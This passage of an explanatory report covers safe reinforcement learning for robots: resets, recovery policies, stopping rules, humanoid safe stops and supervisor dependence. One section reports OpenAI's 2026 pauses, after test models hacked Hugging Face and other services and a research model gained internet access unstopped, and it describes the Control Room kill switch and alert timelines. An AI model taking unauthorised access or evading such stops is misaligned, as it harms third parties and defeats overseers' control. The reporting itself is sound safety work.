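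The number of attempts, N, involves a similar trade-off. With a single attempt, the puck task needed 64 per cent fewer hard resets than standard training. Four attempts reduced the remaining hard resets by another factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter, because a learner in an irreversible state learns nothing while it keeps trying. In the cliff task, extra attempts reduced hard resets to nearly zero without lowering the reward.

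Eysenbach and colleagues advise setting N according to the cost of a hard reset. As a rough calculation for the arm, suppose that half of its jams are irreversible and that a scripted lift clears each of the others 70 per cent of the time. A lift takes 10 seconds and calling a person takes 300, so another lift is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 10/300, or 3.3 per cent. That chance is 35 per cent for the first lift, 16 per cent after one failure, 5.8 after two and 1.8 after three, so the arm should try three times and then call. If a person beside the bench could free the part in 20 seconds, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent, so the arm should call that person at once. The calculation assumes that a failed lift does no harm. If each one might bend a pin, the arm should give up sooner.

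For insertion tasks, the forward and reset policies can swap roles. Eysenbach and colleagues started a simulated peg in its hole, then trained the forward policy to pull it out and the reset policy to put it back. Early aborts kept the peg close to the hole at first and let it move further away as insertion improved. A learner that practised only insertion, with someone removing the peg after each episode, never solved the task.

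All these experiments took place in simulation. The method also treats every hard reset as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Shaik and Venkataraman tested this kind of learner without a hard reset, using a simulated robot that had to pass a region whose pull was stronger than its motors. With the region at its largest, almost every run of Leave No Trace and two other reset-free methods ended inside it. When they weakened the pull so that the robot could escape, no run ended there. Even a small risk adds up over many episodes. If 1 per cent of the arm's episodes ended in an irreversible state and nobody intervened, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of still working after 300 episodes.

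### Rescues that come in time, and those that can't

A recovery policy can also learn from human demonstrations. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained one this way for a real Franka arm in *Failure-Aware RL*. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the arm through successes, failures and recoveries. As in Recovery RL, the recovery policy takes over when a failure looks likely, but this system judges that with a model that predicts the next few steps.

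Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, the method cut failures that needed a person by 73.1 per cent on average, compared with the same learner without protection. The tasks were pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Final performance was about equal on the first task and higher on the other two. The demonstrators had steered the robot arm into the failures they expected, so the result applies to dangers they foresaw.

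Some rescues are physically impossible. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tasks, an arm pushes a cube that may slide off the table. Their detector scored 0.98 or more in most settings at recognising an approaching fall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the arm could not reach round in front of the sliding cube. In a hard setting, the cube fell in 95 per cent of runs whether there was no rescue, a learned rescue, or a rescue that used information from the simulator about which states were irreversible.

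In a mild setting, the rescue apparently did harm. The cube fell in 0.9 per cent of runs without rescue and in 6.7 per cent with the rescue that used information from the simulator. Where rescue cannot work, Shaik and Venkataraman recommend using the detector to call a person early.

### The best reset changes as the learner improves

The most forgiving reset helps a beginner but can hold back a competent learner. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to training wheels, which keep a child safe but eventually have to come off. Their method gives an automatic teacher a library of reset controllers. Each has a set of trigger states, 𝒟ᵢ, and a rule for choosing which safe state to return the learner to.

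A controller protects the learner throughout training if its trigger states surround the set of unsafe states, 𝒟:

- every state in 𝒟 is also in 𝒟ᵢ
- no action taken outside 𝒟ᵢ can lead directly into 𝒟

The learner then cannot reach an unsafe state without first triggering a rescue. On the bench, one action can raise the contact force by about 10 newtons, so the trigger states must include every force above 30 newtons.

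The teacher also limits how often the learner may use its help. Let κ be the expected number of violations per episode that the designers will accept once the teacher has gone, κᵢ the number the teacher tolerates in training, and τᵢ the number of rescues it allows. If

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

then any policy that meets the training limits is also acceptable without the teacher. The reasoning is that each rescue could have been a violation if nobody had stepped in. If the designers accept 0.05 violations per episode and the teacher tolerates none in training, the final policy may need rescuing at most once in twenty episodes.

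In the first experiment, the learner had to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into a lake. A tenth of its moves slipped to the left and another tenth to the right. Two forgiving controllers moved the learner back one step when it came within one or two squares of a lake, and a strict controller sent it back to the start.

| Resets during training | Success afterwards | Failures during training |
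|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| One step back, near a lake | 85.0% | 0 |
| One step back, two squares from a lake | 82.7% | 0 |
| Back to the start | 0% | 0 |
| A forgiving reset, then the strict one | 96.0% | 0 |

Learners that were always reset to the start never got far enough to discover the goal. Those with only forgiving resets found it but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in ways real use would not allow. The successful schedule switched to the strict reset once the learner's return had risen above one set threshold and its rate of rescues had fallen below another.

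In the second experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that it could not sense. The controllers confined it to a funnel above the pad. With a narrow funnel it learned quickly but left much of the space unexplored, and with a wide one it learned slowly. Starting narrow and then widening gave 89.2 per cent successful landings, about the same as the 88.5 per cent with no resets, and an average of 1.7 failures per learner during training compared with 1,251. Without the funnel, though, roughly one landing in ten still failed after training, so avoiding failures during training had not made the learner safe on its own.

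One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work, thought it a strong assumption that the teacher can always save the learner, and noted that many of the rescues amount to teleporting it to safety. Another pointed out that the method may have to train many learners before it finds a good schedule. It used 30 in the grid experiment. Thirty of the arm's 83-hour runs would take 104 days, so engineers would have to find the schedule in simulation or on a similar task. The spacecraft schedule did transfer to learners with noisy sensors and to a smaller network, which is somewhat encouraging. For a single bench, it is probably good enough to write the schedule by hand, so that the arm lifts the part two centimetres and retries in the first week, then returns to the start every time after that.

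### Learners that ask for help

A robot that calls for help only after N failed resets wastes time on resets that can't succeed. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible. The learner asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. Whenever it enters an irreversible state, it receives a reward lower than any the task can give, which teaches it to avoid such states.

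The classifier needs only a few labels from a person. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so she only has to find the point where the recording changes from reversible to irreversible. She judges the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeats this until she finds the point. A 300-step episode needs about nine judgements, which she makes when she comes to reset the robot anyway.

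On two simulated tasks, placing a mug and inserting a peg, the learners requested 80 and 124 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At the arm's ten actions a second, the full run would take 83 hours, with a reset request every 40 to 60 minutes. The peg task also took 2,083 labels, which at five seconds each would take a person nearly three hours.

The classifier can also mistake an irreversible state for a reversible one, in which case the robot doesn't ask for help and stays stuck. After asking for help, Xie and colleagues' learner took random actions to gather more examples, which improved learning in a maze task. But on a bench with a part wedged in its socket, random actions could easily break the socket.

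In more recent work, the person's help also reduces how often robots call for help later. *Recova* (2026) describes robots that first try a learned or programmed recovery, check that it has restored the scene, and call a person only when no recovery fits. The person's demonstration then becomes training data. The human intervention rate fell from 87.5 per cent to zero over four rounds of data collection, though the evidence for a complete drop comes from a single task.

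Resetting too rarely also hurts learning. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that train without regular resets, objects eventually drifted out of reach, and the policy then earned no reward. With a budget of 1,000 resets each, only the methods that reset every unrecoverable scene kept improving.

### Automatic resets on real robots

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which replaces the human corrector with rules built from one recorded demonstration. It trains real arms on tasks such as inserting a plug and hanging a spoon on a hook. The engineers mark two points on the recording, a safe position and a later one where the object is in stable contact with its target.

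The system steers the gripper back when it strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the recording, unless that would undo progress. If the gripper advances less than 5 millimetres in 20 steps between the two marked points, the system treats it as stuck, moves it to the safe position, and replays the recording up to the point of contact. After an episode that succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the system turns off all this help.

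AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 trials on all six tasks. On five of them, it took no longer to learn than HIL-SERL, which relies on human corrections. It learned to hang the spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. In the later comparison by Lin, Deng and colleagues, HIL-SERL did better.

Liu and colleagues also tested removing the parts one at a time. With steering but no recovery, training went worse than with neither, because the steering could lead the arm into positions where it was about to get stuck. They acknowledge that recovery from a single recording cannot handle very diverse failures. Someone also still had to mark each success by hand.

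Xiao and colleagues went further towards unattended training. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, built the reset routine for each task with feedback from people, then improved the policies on their own. If the robot leaves a set safety region, the attempt counts as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. To save time, the routine often returns the robot to the start of the hardest phase, for example with a pin already held above its hole. When the task is to seat a graphics card, the routine finds the card, checks its grip by torque as it pulls the card out, and parks it for the next attempt.

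Walking robots are harder to reset because they fall over. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) cites a system in which a second robot teaches a humanoid, resets it and provides safety support.

### What resets cost in time

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) logged every second on a small home-built arm. One policy put a cube in a tray and the other took it out, so each reset the other's task. After every attempt, the arm returned to a fixed home position, which took about 5 seconds. Without that step, the first policy had failed all five attempts, because each one began wherever the last had ended.

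The robot spent about a quarter of its 51 minutes returning home and waiting for the camera check of the result. A person took 8.8 seconds to respond to a reset request, and one repair took 130 seconds.

They also compared two rules for handling failures. Under the first, the robot kept trying as long as the cube was within reach. Under the second, it also called a person after two failures in a row, which doubled the requests for help per success and saved no robot time. Attempts to place the cube straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times in 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 in 47. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the robot needn't call a person after a failure that leaves the scene intact. Leave No Trace instead applies its limit N to failed resets, which do suggest that the robot is stuck.

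The same figures give an estimate for the arm with the metal part, assuming a 5-second scripted reset after every episode and a further 130-second hard reset after one episode in a hundred.

| Arrangement | Seconds lost per episode | Resets per hour (30 s episodes) | Time lost (30 s episodes) | Time lost (10 s episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted reset only | 5 | 103 | 14% | 33% |
| Plus hard resets, person at hand | 6.3 | 99 | 17% | 39% |
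| Plus hard resets, person arrives after 30 minutes | 24.3 | 66 | 45% | 71% |
| Person resets every episode by hand | 8.8 | 93 | 23% | 47% |

Resets take up a larger share of the time as the learner gets faster, because each reset takes as long as before. A quicker reset routine therefore helps more late in training than early on.

In the third row, waiting takes much longer than the repair. With 30-second episodes, the 10,000-episode run takes 151 hours instead of 97. If a rescue policy cut the hard resets by 73 per cent, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the run would take about 112 hours. Resetting every episode by hand would keep a person at the bench for 108 hours and cost about $4,300, although it looks efficient in the table.

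Hard resets waste more time at night. With one hard reset per hundred episodes, the arm works for about an hour on average before it needs a person. If it gets stuck at eight in the evening and nobody comes until eight the next morning, it loses twelve hours, almost as much as all 10,000 scripted resets combined.

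## When should the training run itself be stopped?

Engineers should stop a training run when they can no longer trust the safeguards for the next attempt. For example, if a wrist sensor reads 6 newtons too low, the supervisor will underestimate the force of every hard push until someone replaces the sensor. A jammed part doesn't require ending the run, because the arm or a technician can free it and the next episode is as safe as the last.

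### What a stop buys and what it costs

A stopped machine doesn't depend on its safeguards. In the illustrative run, the arm attempts about 1.2 violations an hour, and a working supervisor misses one in a hundred. If the supervisor has failed completely, all of them get through, costing about $2,400 an hour at $2,000 each. If an idle bench costs $50 an hour, an hour's pause is worthwhile when the chance that the supervisor has failed is more than about 2 per cent. If a violation causes only a $5 scrape, the pause isn't worthwhile even when the supervisor has certainly failed.

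Stopping also gives people time to find the cause while the evidence is intact. A jammed part, for example, is still wedged at the same angle, and the reading that went wrong isn't buried under thousands of later ones.

Stopping a run means lost learning and idle equipment. Restarting is also risky, because the bench may have changed in the meantime. People are under pressure not to stop a run because the losses are immediate and easy to trace to whoever ordered the stop, while nobody sees the accident it prevented. If the team agrees on stopping rules before the run starts, the person at the bench can point to a rule instead of defending a hunch.

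### Pausing, going back or abandoning

| Choice | What the engineers lose | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume | Idle time | The cause lies outside the learner and its data are sound | The bench no longer matches the saved files |
| Return to an earlier saved version | All training since that version | Bad data have distorted the learning | The same cause leads back to the same behaviour |
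| Abandon the run | All the training | The reward, the limits or the equipment are wrong | A new learner repeats the dangerous early exploration |

Suppose the engineers save the arm's policy every five hours, and at hour 52 they find that the wrist sensor has read 6 newtons low since hour 41. If they replace the sensor and resume, they keep all 52 hours of training, including 11 in which the arm was learning that a 44-newton push is acceptable because the sensor read it as 38. Going back to the version from hour 40 loses 12 hours of training but removes that lesson. If the method is off-policy, the engineers must also delete the recordings made since hour 41, or the restored policy will learn from them again.

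An earlier version of the policy may not be safer, since learners can forget dangers and relearn them, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it. If the arm pushes too hard because the reward favours speed, the restored policy will probably end up pushing too hard again. In that case it is better to abandon the run and change the reward, however many hours have gone into it.

### Is the stop itself safe?

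The stop categories differ in what must still work for the stop to succeed. Category 0 cuts the power immediately and does not depend on the controller, because the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes close. Category 1 cuts the power only after a controlled standstill. It is gentler, and an arm can follow a planned path away from the socket, but the controller has to keep working until the machine stops. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power if the controlled stop takes too long.

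Cutting the power is very reliable. In the Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the two monitored switches that cut the power account for only about 1.5 of the 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. Their walking robot can't use this method because a humanoid falls over without power. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which requires power, sensors and a working balance controller. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, since machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe.

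Safety engineers don't worry about a fixed machine stopping too abruptly, but a humanoid that does so may tip over. A software fault can still bring the robot down a minute after it has stopped. Ding and colleagues say only that their stop tentatively resembles category 1, because they have not settled when, or whether, the power goes off.

In 12 trials, the team cut contact with the safety controller by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired link or halting the controller's processor. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. With only 12 trials, however, the true rate of falls in such stops could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

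The more serious limitation is that all four methods left the robot's own balance controller running. The tests show that the robot can stop without outside instructions, but not what happens when that controller fails, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this for the same model of robot, a Unitree G1, while it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the room and put it down. The network estimates

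V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state x ends in the standing pose within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way

To obtain training examples, the team recorded states during the task, loaded each one into a simulator and ran the stop from there, because testing this on the real robot would have broken it. A stop succeeded from most states, so random sampling mostly produced examples the network already predicted well. The team therefore sampled more densely from the stretches where its predictions were worst. With 7,339 examples chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 78.3 per cent when trained on about as many evenly spaced examples.

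The simulated stop failed in roughly a third of the states sampled evenly from the real robot's runs. Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The stop keeps the feet still and raises both arms to a standard position, and the arms hit something on the way. A pause that isn't urgent can therefore wait a few seconds until the arms are clear.

Catching more unsafe states means rejecting more safe ones. The table shows three settings of the network's decision threshold in simulation.

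| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Sun and colleagues argue that an accuracy above 99 per cent meets the demands of safety integrity level 2. The number is in that range, but a level applies to the whole protective function, including its sensors and computer, under the conditions in which it will operate. When the team raised the simulated floor friction, one version recognised only 74.7 per cent of unsafe states, down from 88.8, apparently because the robot tripped in ways that were not in the network's training data. Caiwu Ding, an author of both papers, and his Siemens colleagues write that such a monitor gives a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

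On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70 per cent of the safe ones. The safe and unsafe labels came from simulated stops, so these figures measure agreement with the simulator.

If the monitor predicts that a stop will fail, the robot still needs a fallback. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), the robot chooses between an upright stop and a fall with its joints damped. It attempts the upright stop only if two separate estimates were both favourable for five readings in a row before the stop command, so the check causes no delay. The rule wrongly allowed 31 of the 797 simulated stops that would have ended in a fall, and rejected about 10 per cent of the stops that would have succeeded.

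In a larger simulated test, the upright stop worked in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 attempts. It worked much less often once the robot was moving faster than 2 to 3 metres per second, so capping the walking speed during training is an easy way to keep the stop usable. The physical robot did worse when the team triggered stops near the most dangerous moment of a motion, falling in 1 to 3 of 30 attempts on each of the three easiest motions and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recognise when continuing briefly would bring the robot back to a state where it can stop.

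### Rules to agree before the run

A violation of a hard limit should stop the run, even if it did no harm. If the supervisor has to step in 100 times and fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent, so the arm's team should expect to stop about once. If the team can't accept that, either the supervisor isn't good enough or the limit was really a budget that allows some violations.

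An unforeseen hazard should also stop the run. Suppose the arm flicks a part off the bench towards a colleague's chair. No constraint covers flying parts, so the supervisor cannot catch the next one, however reliably it has caught force violations.

The run should also be stopped when a protective layer fails, even if the team discovers the failure in a routine check before it has caused any harm. The bench looks the same after the supervisor fails, but in the illustrative run the average number of violations that get through rises from 0.19 with both the supervisor and the operator in place to 10 with the operator alone, about fifty times as many.

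The remaining rule uses the rate of interventions, which can reveal trouble before any violation happens. Unlike the other rules, it requires some statistics, because the rate varies by chance.

### How many interventions are too many?

Suppose the arm has settled at an average of 2 interventions an hour. If they occur independently, the number in any hour follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of 8 or more is

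P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ e⁻² · 2ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 0 to 7, ≈ 0.0011

That is about 0.1 per cent, so an hour with 8 interventions looks like strong evidence that something has changed. But a long run offers many chances for a coincidence. Over 100 hours, the chance of at least one such hour when nothing is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.0011)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

A 10 per cent chance of a false alarm during a run is usually worth accepting. If each false alarm takes two hours to check, the run loses about 13 minutes on average.

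The rule detects sudden trouble well but gradual trouble poorly. If the true rate jumps to 12 interventions an hour, the next hour reaches 8 about nine times in ten. If the rate only doubles to 4, an hour reaches 8 just 5 per cent of the time, and the team would wait 20 hours on average for the rule to trigger. Counting over ten hours helps. Stopping at 32 or more interventions in that time, when 20 are normal, catches a doubling about nine times in ten, with about an 8 per cent chance of a false alarm over the run. If the team uses both rules, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 18 per cent.

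The independence assumption can fail badly, because one crooked part may trigger two interventions within seconds. If interventions always came in pairs, with one pair an hour on average, the chance of 8 or more in an hour would be 1.9 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm over 100 hours would be about 85 per cent. The simplest remedy is to count each episode at most once, however many times the supervisor acts in it.

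The normal rate of emergency stops also falls as the learner improves. In Thumm and colleagues' simulations, stops were up to three times as frequent early in training as on average. A limit that suits the first week will be too lax by the third, so the team should update it using recent periods of normal training.

Too few interventions can also be a warning. If the supervisor usually intervenes twice an hour, the chance of four hours without an intervention is about 0.03 per cent. The arm may have improved, or the supervisor may have stopped working. The team can find out which without ending the run by turning the motors off and sending the supervisor a command it should reject.

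### Why a person must restart it

Ding and colleagues' safety controller keeps any stop in force even after its trigger has gone. An operator has to clear the area or release the emergency button, then confirm at a control panel. The standards for emergency stops and for the electrical equipment of machines share this principle of no automatic restart.

A safety signal can clear while the hazard remains. A person who walks through a light curtain breaks the beams only for a moment, and they are clear again once she is standing next to the robot, where she is in the most danger. Similarly, a loose sensor cable may give good readings again after ten minutes and bad ones after twenty.

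Programs that schedule training jobs often restart any job that stops unexpectedly. Restarting is useful after a computer crash but dangerous after a safety stop, so the scheduler needs a different signal for each.

Before the arm restarts, someone should find the cause of the fault, or at least replace whatever could have produced it, and replay the recorded event to check that the repaired supervisor rejects it. The first episodes should then run slowly with an operator watching. It makes sense to let anyone stop the run but only a few people restart it, since a needless stop wastes an hour and a premature restart may break the bench. It is unknown how often restarts go wrong on a humanoid. Ding and colleagues planned to test repeated restarts but have left the results for a later study.

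### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The largest public examples of stopped training come from OpenAI, which trains language models that write code and use software tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI first halted output from its most advanced models in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

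OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Part of the reason was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the top risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company was concerned that the model might outgrow safeguards designed for weaker ones, though nothing in the training had broken. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of such concerns.

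OpenAI also set a stopping rule for the most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the job. Requiring evidence to continue is right when the delay caused by a pause matters little compared with the possible harm.

A month later a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

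OpenAI paused its frontier training on September 20 and resumed on October 1. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says it used teams of its own models to look for weaknesses in the training environment and fixed what they found. This kind of testing is now part of the safety case (a written argument with evidence) that OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed.

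In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. Once a person or monitoring program orders a stop, the system refuses the job's further requests, and any output in progress ends within 35 seconds. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change constantly. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

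That last feature is possible because a language model can stop producing output without falling over. OpenAI can therefore make refusal the default, as a factory can with cutting the power. The makers of a humanoid robot can't make shutdown the default, because the robot could fall. But refusal only prevents further output and doesn't undo anything the model has already done.

The 35 seconds are also a small part of the whole response. OpenAI's August targets allow 30 minutes to raise an alert after monitoring finds something of concern, and another 30 for the teams to decide, so the response can take just over an hour including the stop. A faster switch would save almost no time. Letting the monitoring program order the stop would save half an hour, but it would also stop more jobs unnecessarily.

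OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as producing the model output it checks, and it wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that each stage from research to release now requires a safety review and that the stricter requirements slow its releases. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for this reason.

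刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's August pause came when investors were complaining of slow growth and its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, says OpenAI believed the pause had hurt it competitively and didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed shared standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind.

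Yicai's article also reports that outside commentators suspected a laboratory could call a pause a safety measure when its training was simply going badly. They could not check this, because the people who ordered the pause also judged when it was safe to end it.

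## What does the learner learn from being interrupted?

Every response to a violation changes the data the learner trains on. If a supervisor replaces the learner's action, the data won't show what that action would have done. An operator's correction adds movements that the policy would not have made. A reset cuts an attempt short. If engineers stop the run and go back to a policy saved before an accident, the accident is lost from the data unless someone adds it back. The learner adapts to whatever the training program records, so engineers have to decide what it should record.

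### Recording one blocked push

In the tilted-part example, the measured force at the wrist is 34 newtons and the policy proposes to push down 1 millimetre, which would raise the force to 44. The supervisor shortens the movement to half a millimetre, and the force reaches 39. A training record normally holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Here the two states are known, but the engineers must decide which action and reward to record, and whether to mark the episode as over.

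| What the program stores | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|
| The proposed push, usual reward | Pushing 1 mm from 34 newtons leads to 39 newtons and does no harm |
| The executed push, usual reward | Pushing 0.5 mm leads to 39 newtons; nothing about pushing 1 mm |
| The proposed push with a penalty | Pushing 1 mm here costs something |
| The proposed push and an end of episode | Pushing 1 mm here forfeits all later reward |
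| The executed push, plus a predicted outcome for the proposed one | Pushing 0.5 mm leads to 39 newtons, and 1 mm would have led to 44 |

The first record accurately describes the arm and supervisor together, but not the arm alone, so it is good data if the supervisor stays permanently and misleading if it doesn't. The second is accurate for the arm alone, but an on-policy method can't easily use it because its policy did not choose the half-millimetre push. The last gives the most information but depends on a good prediction. Hamilton and colleagues describe it as a method for off-policy learners and leave testing it to later work.

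Recording an interruption as the end of an episode can sharply lower the learner's estimate of the action that preceded it. Many methods estimate an action's value as r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and V(s′) is the expected return from the next state, and drop the second term when the episode ends. If r is 0, γ is 0.99 and V(s′) is 0.8, the estimate falls from 0.79 to 0. That may be the right lesson when the policy caused the stop. If the operator pressed hold to answer the telephone, the program should record a pause and keep the second term, or the learner will come to avoid a good position.

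### Learning to lean on the supervisor

A policy trained under a supervisor can become dependent on it. Hamilton and colleagues measured how often this happens by training 880 learners, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, supervisor and training set-up. The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions.

They used one on-policy algorithm, PPO, and one off-policy algorithm, SAC. The four supervisors were a simplex switch and a barrier filter, each with either a safe set written down in advance or one found by simulating the fallback. The five training set-ups were

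- no supervisor
- no supervisor, with a penalty for violations
- a supervisor, with the proposed action stored
- the same, with a penalty for each intervention
- a supervisor, with the executed action stored

The team then tested every final policy 100 times with the supervisor on and 100 times with it off.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started at rest, 100 to 150 metres away, and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The supervisor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The table shows some of the results for PPO in two dimensions.

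| Supervisor during training | Penalty | Docked, supervisor on | Docked, supervisor off | Steps over a limit per episode, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Simplex, simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Simplex, written safe set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Simplex, written safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Barrier filter, written safe set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
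| Barrier filter, written safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |

The policies in the first row depended most clearly on the supervisor, docking in 92 per cent of episodes with it and 34 per cent without it. Those in the third row docked about as often without the supervisor as with it, but the last column shows that they broke a speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. The success rate alone would have suggested that they no longer needed the supervisor.

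Penalising interventions sometimes prevents the learner from depending on the supervisor. With the simplex switch and the simulated fallback, penalised learners in three-dimensional docking succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes with the supervisor and 92 per cent without it, and exceeded a limit on about one step per episode when it was off. In two-dimensional docking, learners with the same penalty succeeded in 73 per cent of episodes with the supervisor and 46 per cent without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training under a supervisor always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines which learners develop it.

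The results vary a good deal with the random seed. The team retrained the learners that had a penalty but no supervisor for each of the four two-dimensional comparisons, apparently in the same way each time, and their success rate without a supervisor ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. A ten-point difference between two rows of the table therefore means little, but a drop from 92 to 34 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

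On the pendulum task, learners trained on the proposed action showed almost no dependence, probably because their reward already favoured staying upright, which was also the constraint. In docking, by contrast, a learner rewarded for closing the distance gains by exceeding the speed limit. Dependence is most likely where breaking the constraint increases reward, as it does for an arm that inserts parts faster by pushing harder.

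PPO learned badly when the executed action was stored. It docked in at most 3 per cent of episodes under any supervisor. On the pendulum task, it kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the supervisor but for only about 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the interventions left the learner too little room to explore. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, learned well from the same records on the pendulum. But it almost never learned to dock in any set-up, partly because the reward had been tuned for PPO, so we can't tell from this study whether off-policy learners cope better on harder tasks.

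Across all the experiments, the most reliable set-up was the penalty with no supervisor. It is suitable only where violations during training are harmless, as in simulation. Otherwise, the team recommends a supervisor plus a penalty.

### What a penalty adds

A later experiment separates the two ingredients more cleanly. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated point to reach a goal among obstacles, with a barrier filter, a penalty, both or neither. The penalty for each action was

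min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u_policy − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term is negative when the proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and becomes more negative as the breach gets larger. The second measures how far the filter moved the action. It is 0 if the filter changed nothing, −0.63 if the change equals σ, and never below −1. The learner is therefore penalised for the action it proposed, even though the filter prevented it.

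| Training | Reached the goal, filter on | Reached the goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 random test layouts. The filter-only policy lost 60 points without its filter and ended up worse than a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, which had hit obstacles during training and learned from them.

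The last two rows differ less than the case for combining the methods would suggest. With the filter off at test time, training with both the filter and the penalty gained less than one point over training with the penalty alone, which chance could explain. The gap was clearer when the team disturbed the point's motion at random, at 91.7 against 87.6 per cent. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

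Yang and colleagues also ran a policy trained with both on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with no filter. It walked around obstacles when commanded to walk into them and climbed steps 0.3 metres high, but they report no failure rate for the robot. They prefer to leave the filter off on hardware because noisy position estimates can mislead it. In their simulation, leaving it off raised failures from 1 in 100 to about 7 in 100. That may be a reasonable trade for a walking robot on a flight of steps, but it isn't for the arm and a $2,000 camera, because the supervisor is already built and needs almost no resources to keep running.

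### If the supervisor stays

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* contains a theorem that seems to contradict all this. The learner trains under a perfect supervisor, which blocks every action that leads out of the safe set and no others, and keeps that supervisor after training. Under these conditions, every training episode stays safe, whatever actions the learner proposes, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges here. The learned policy, run through the supervisor, approaches the best return that any perfectly safe policy could earn.

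The assumptions are strict:

- every episode starts inside the safe set
- the rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the workings of the world change over time
- a perfect supervisor exists and does not change either

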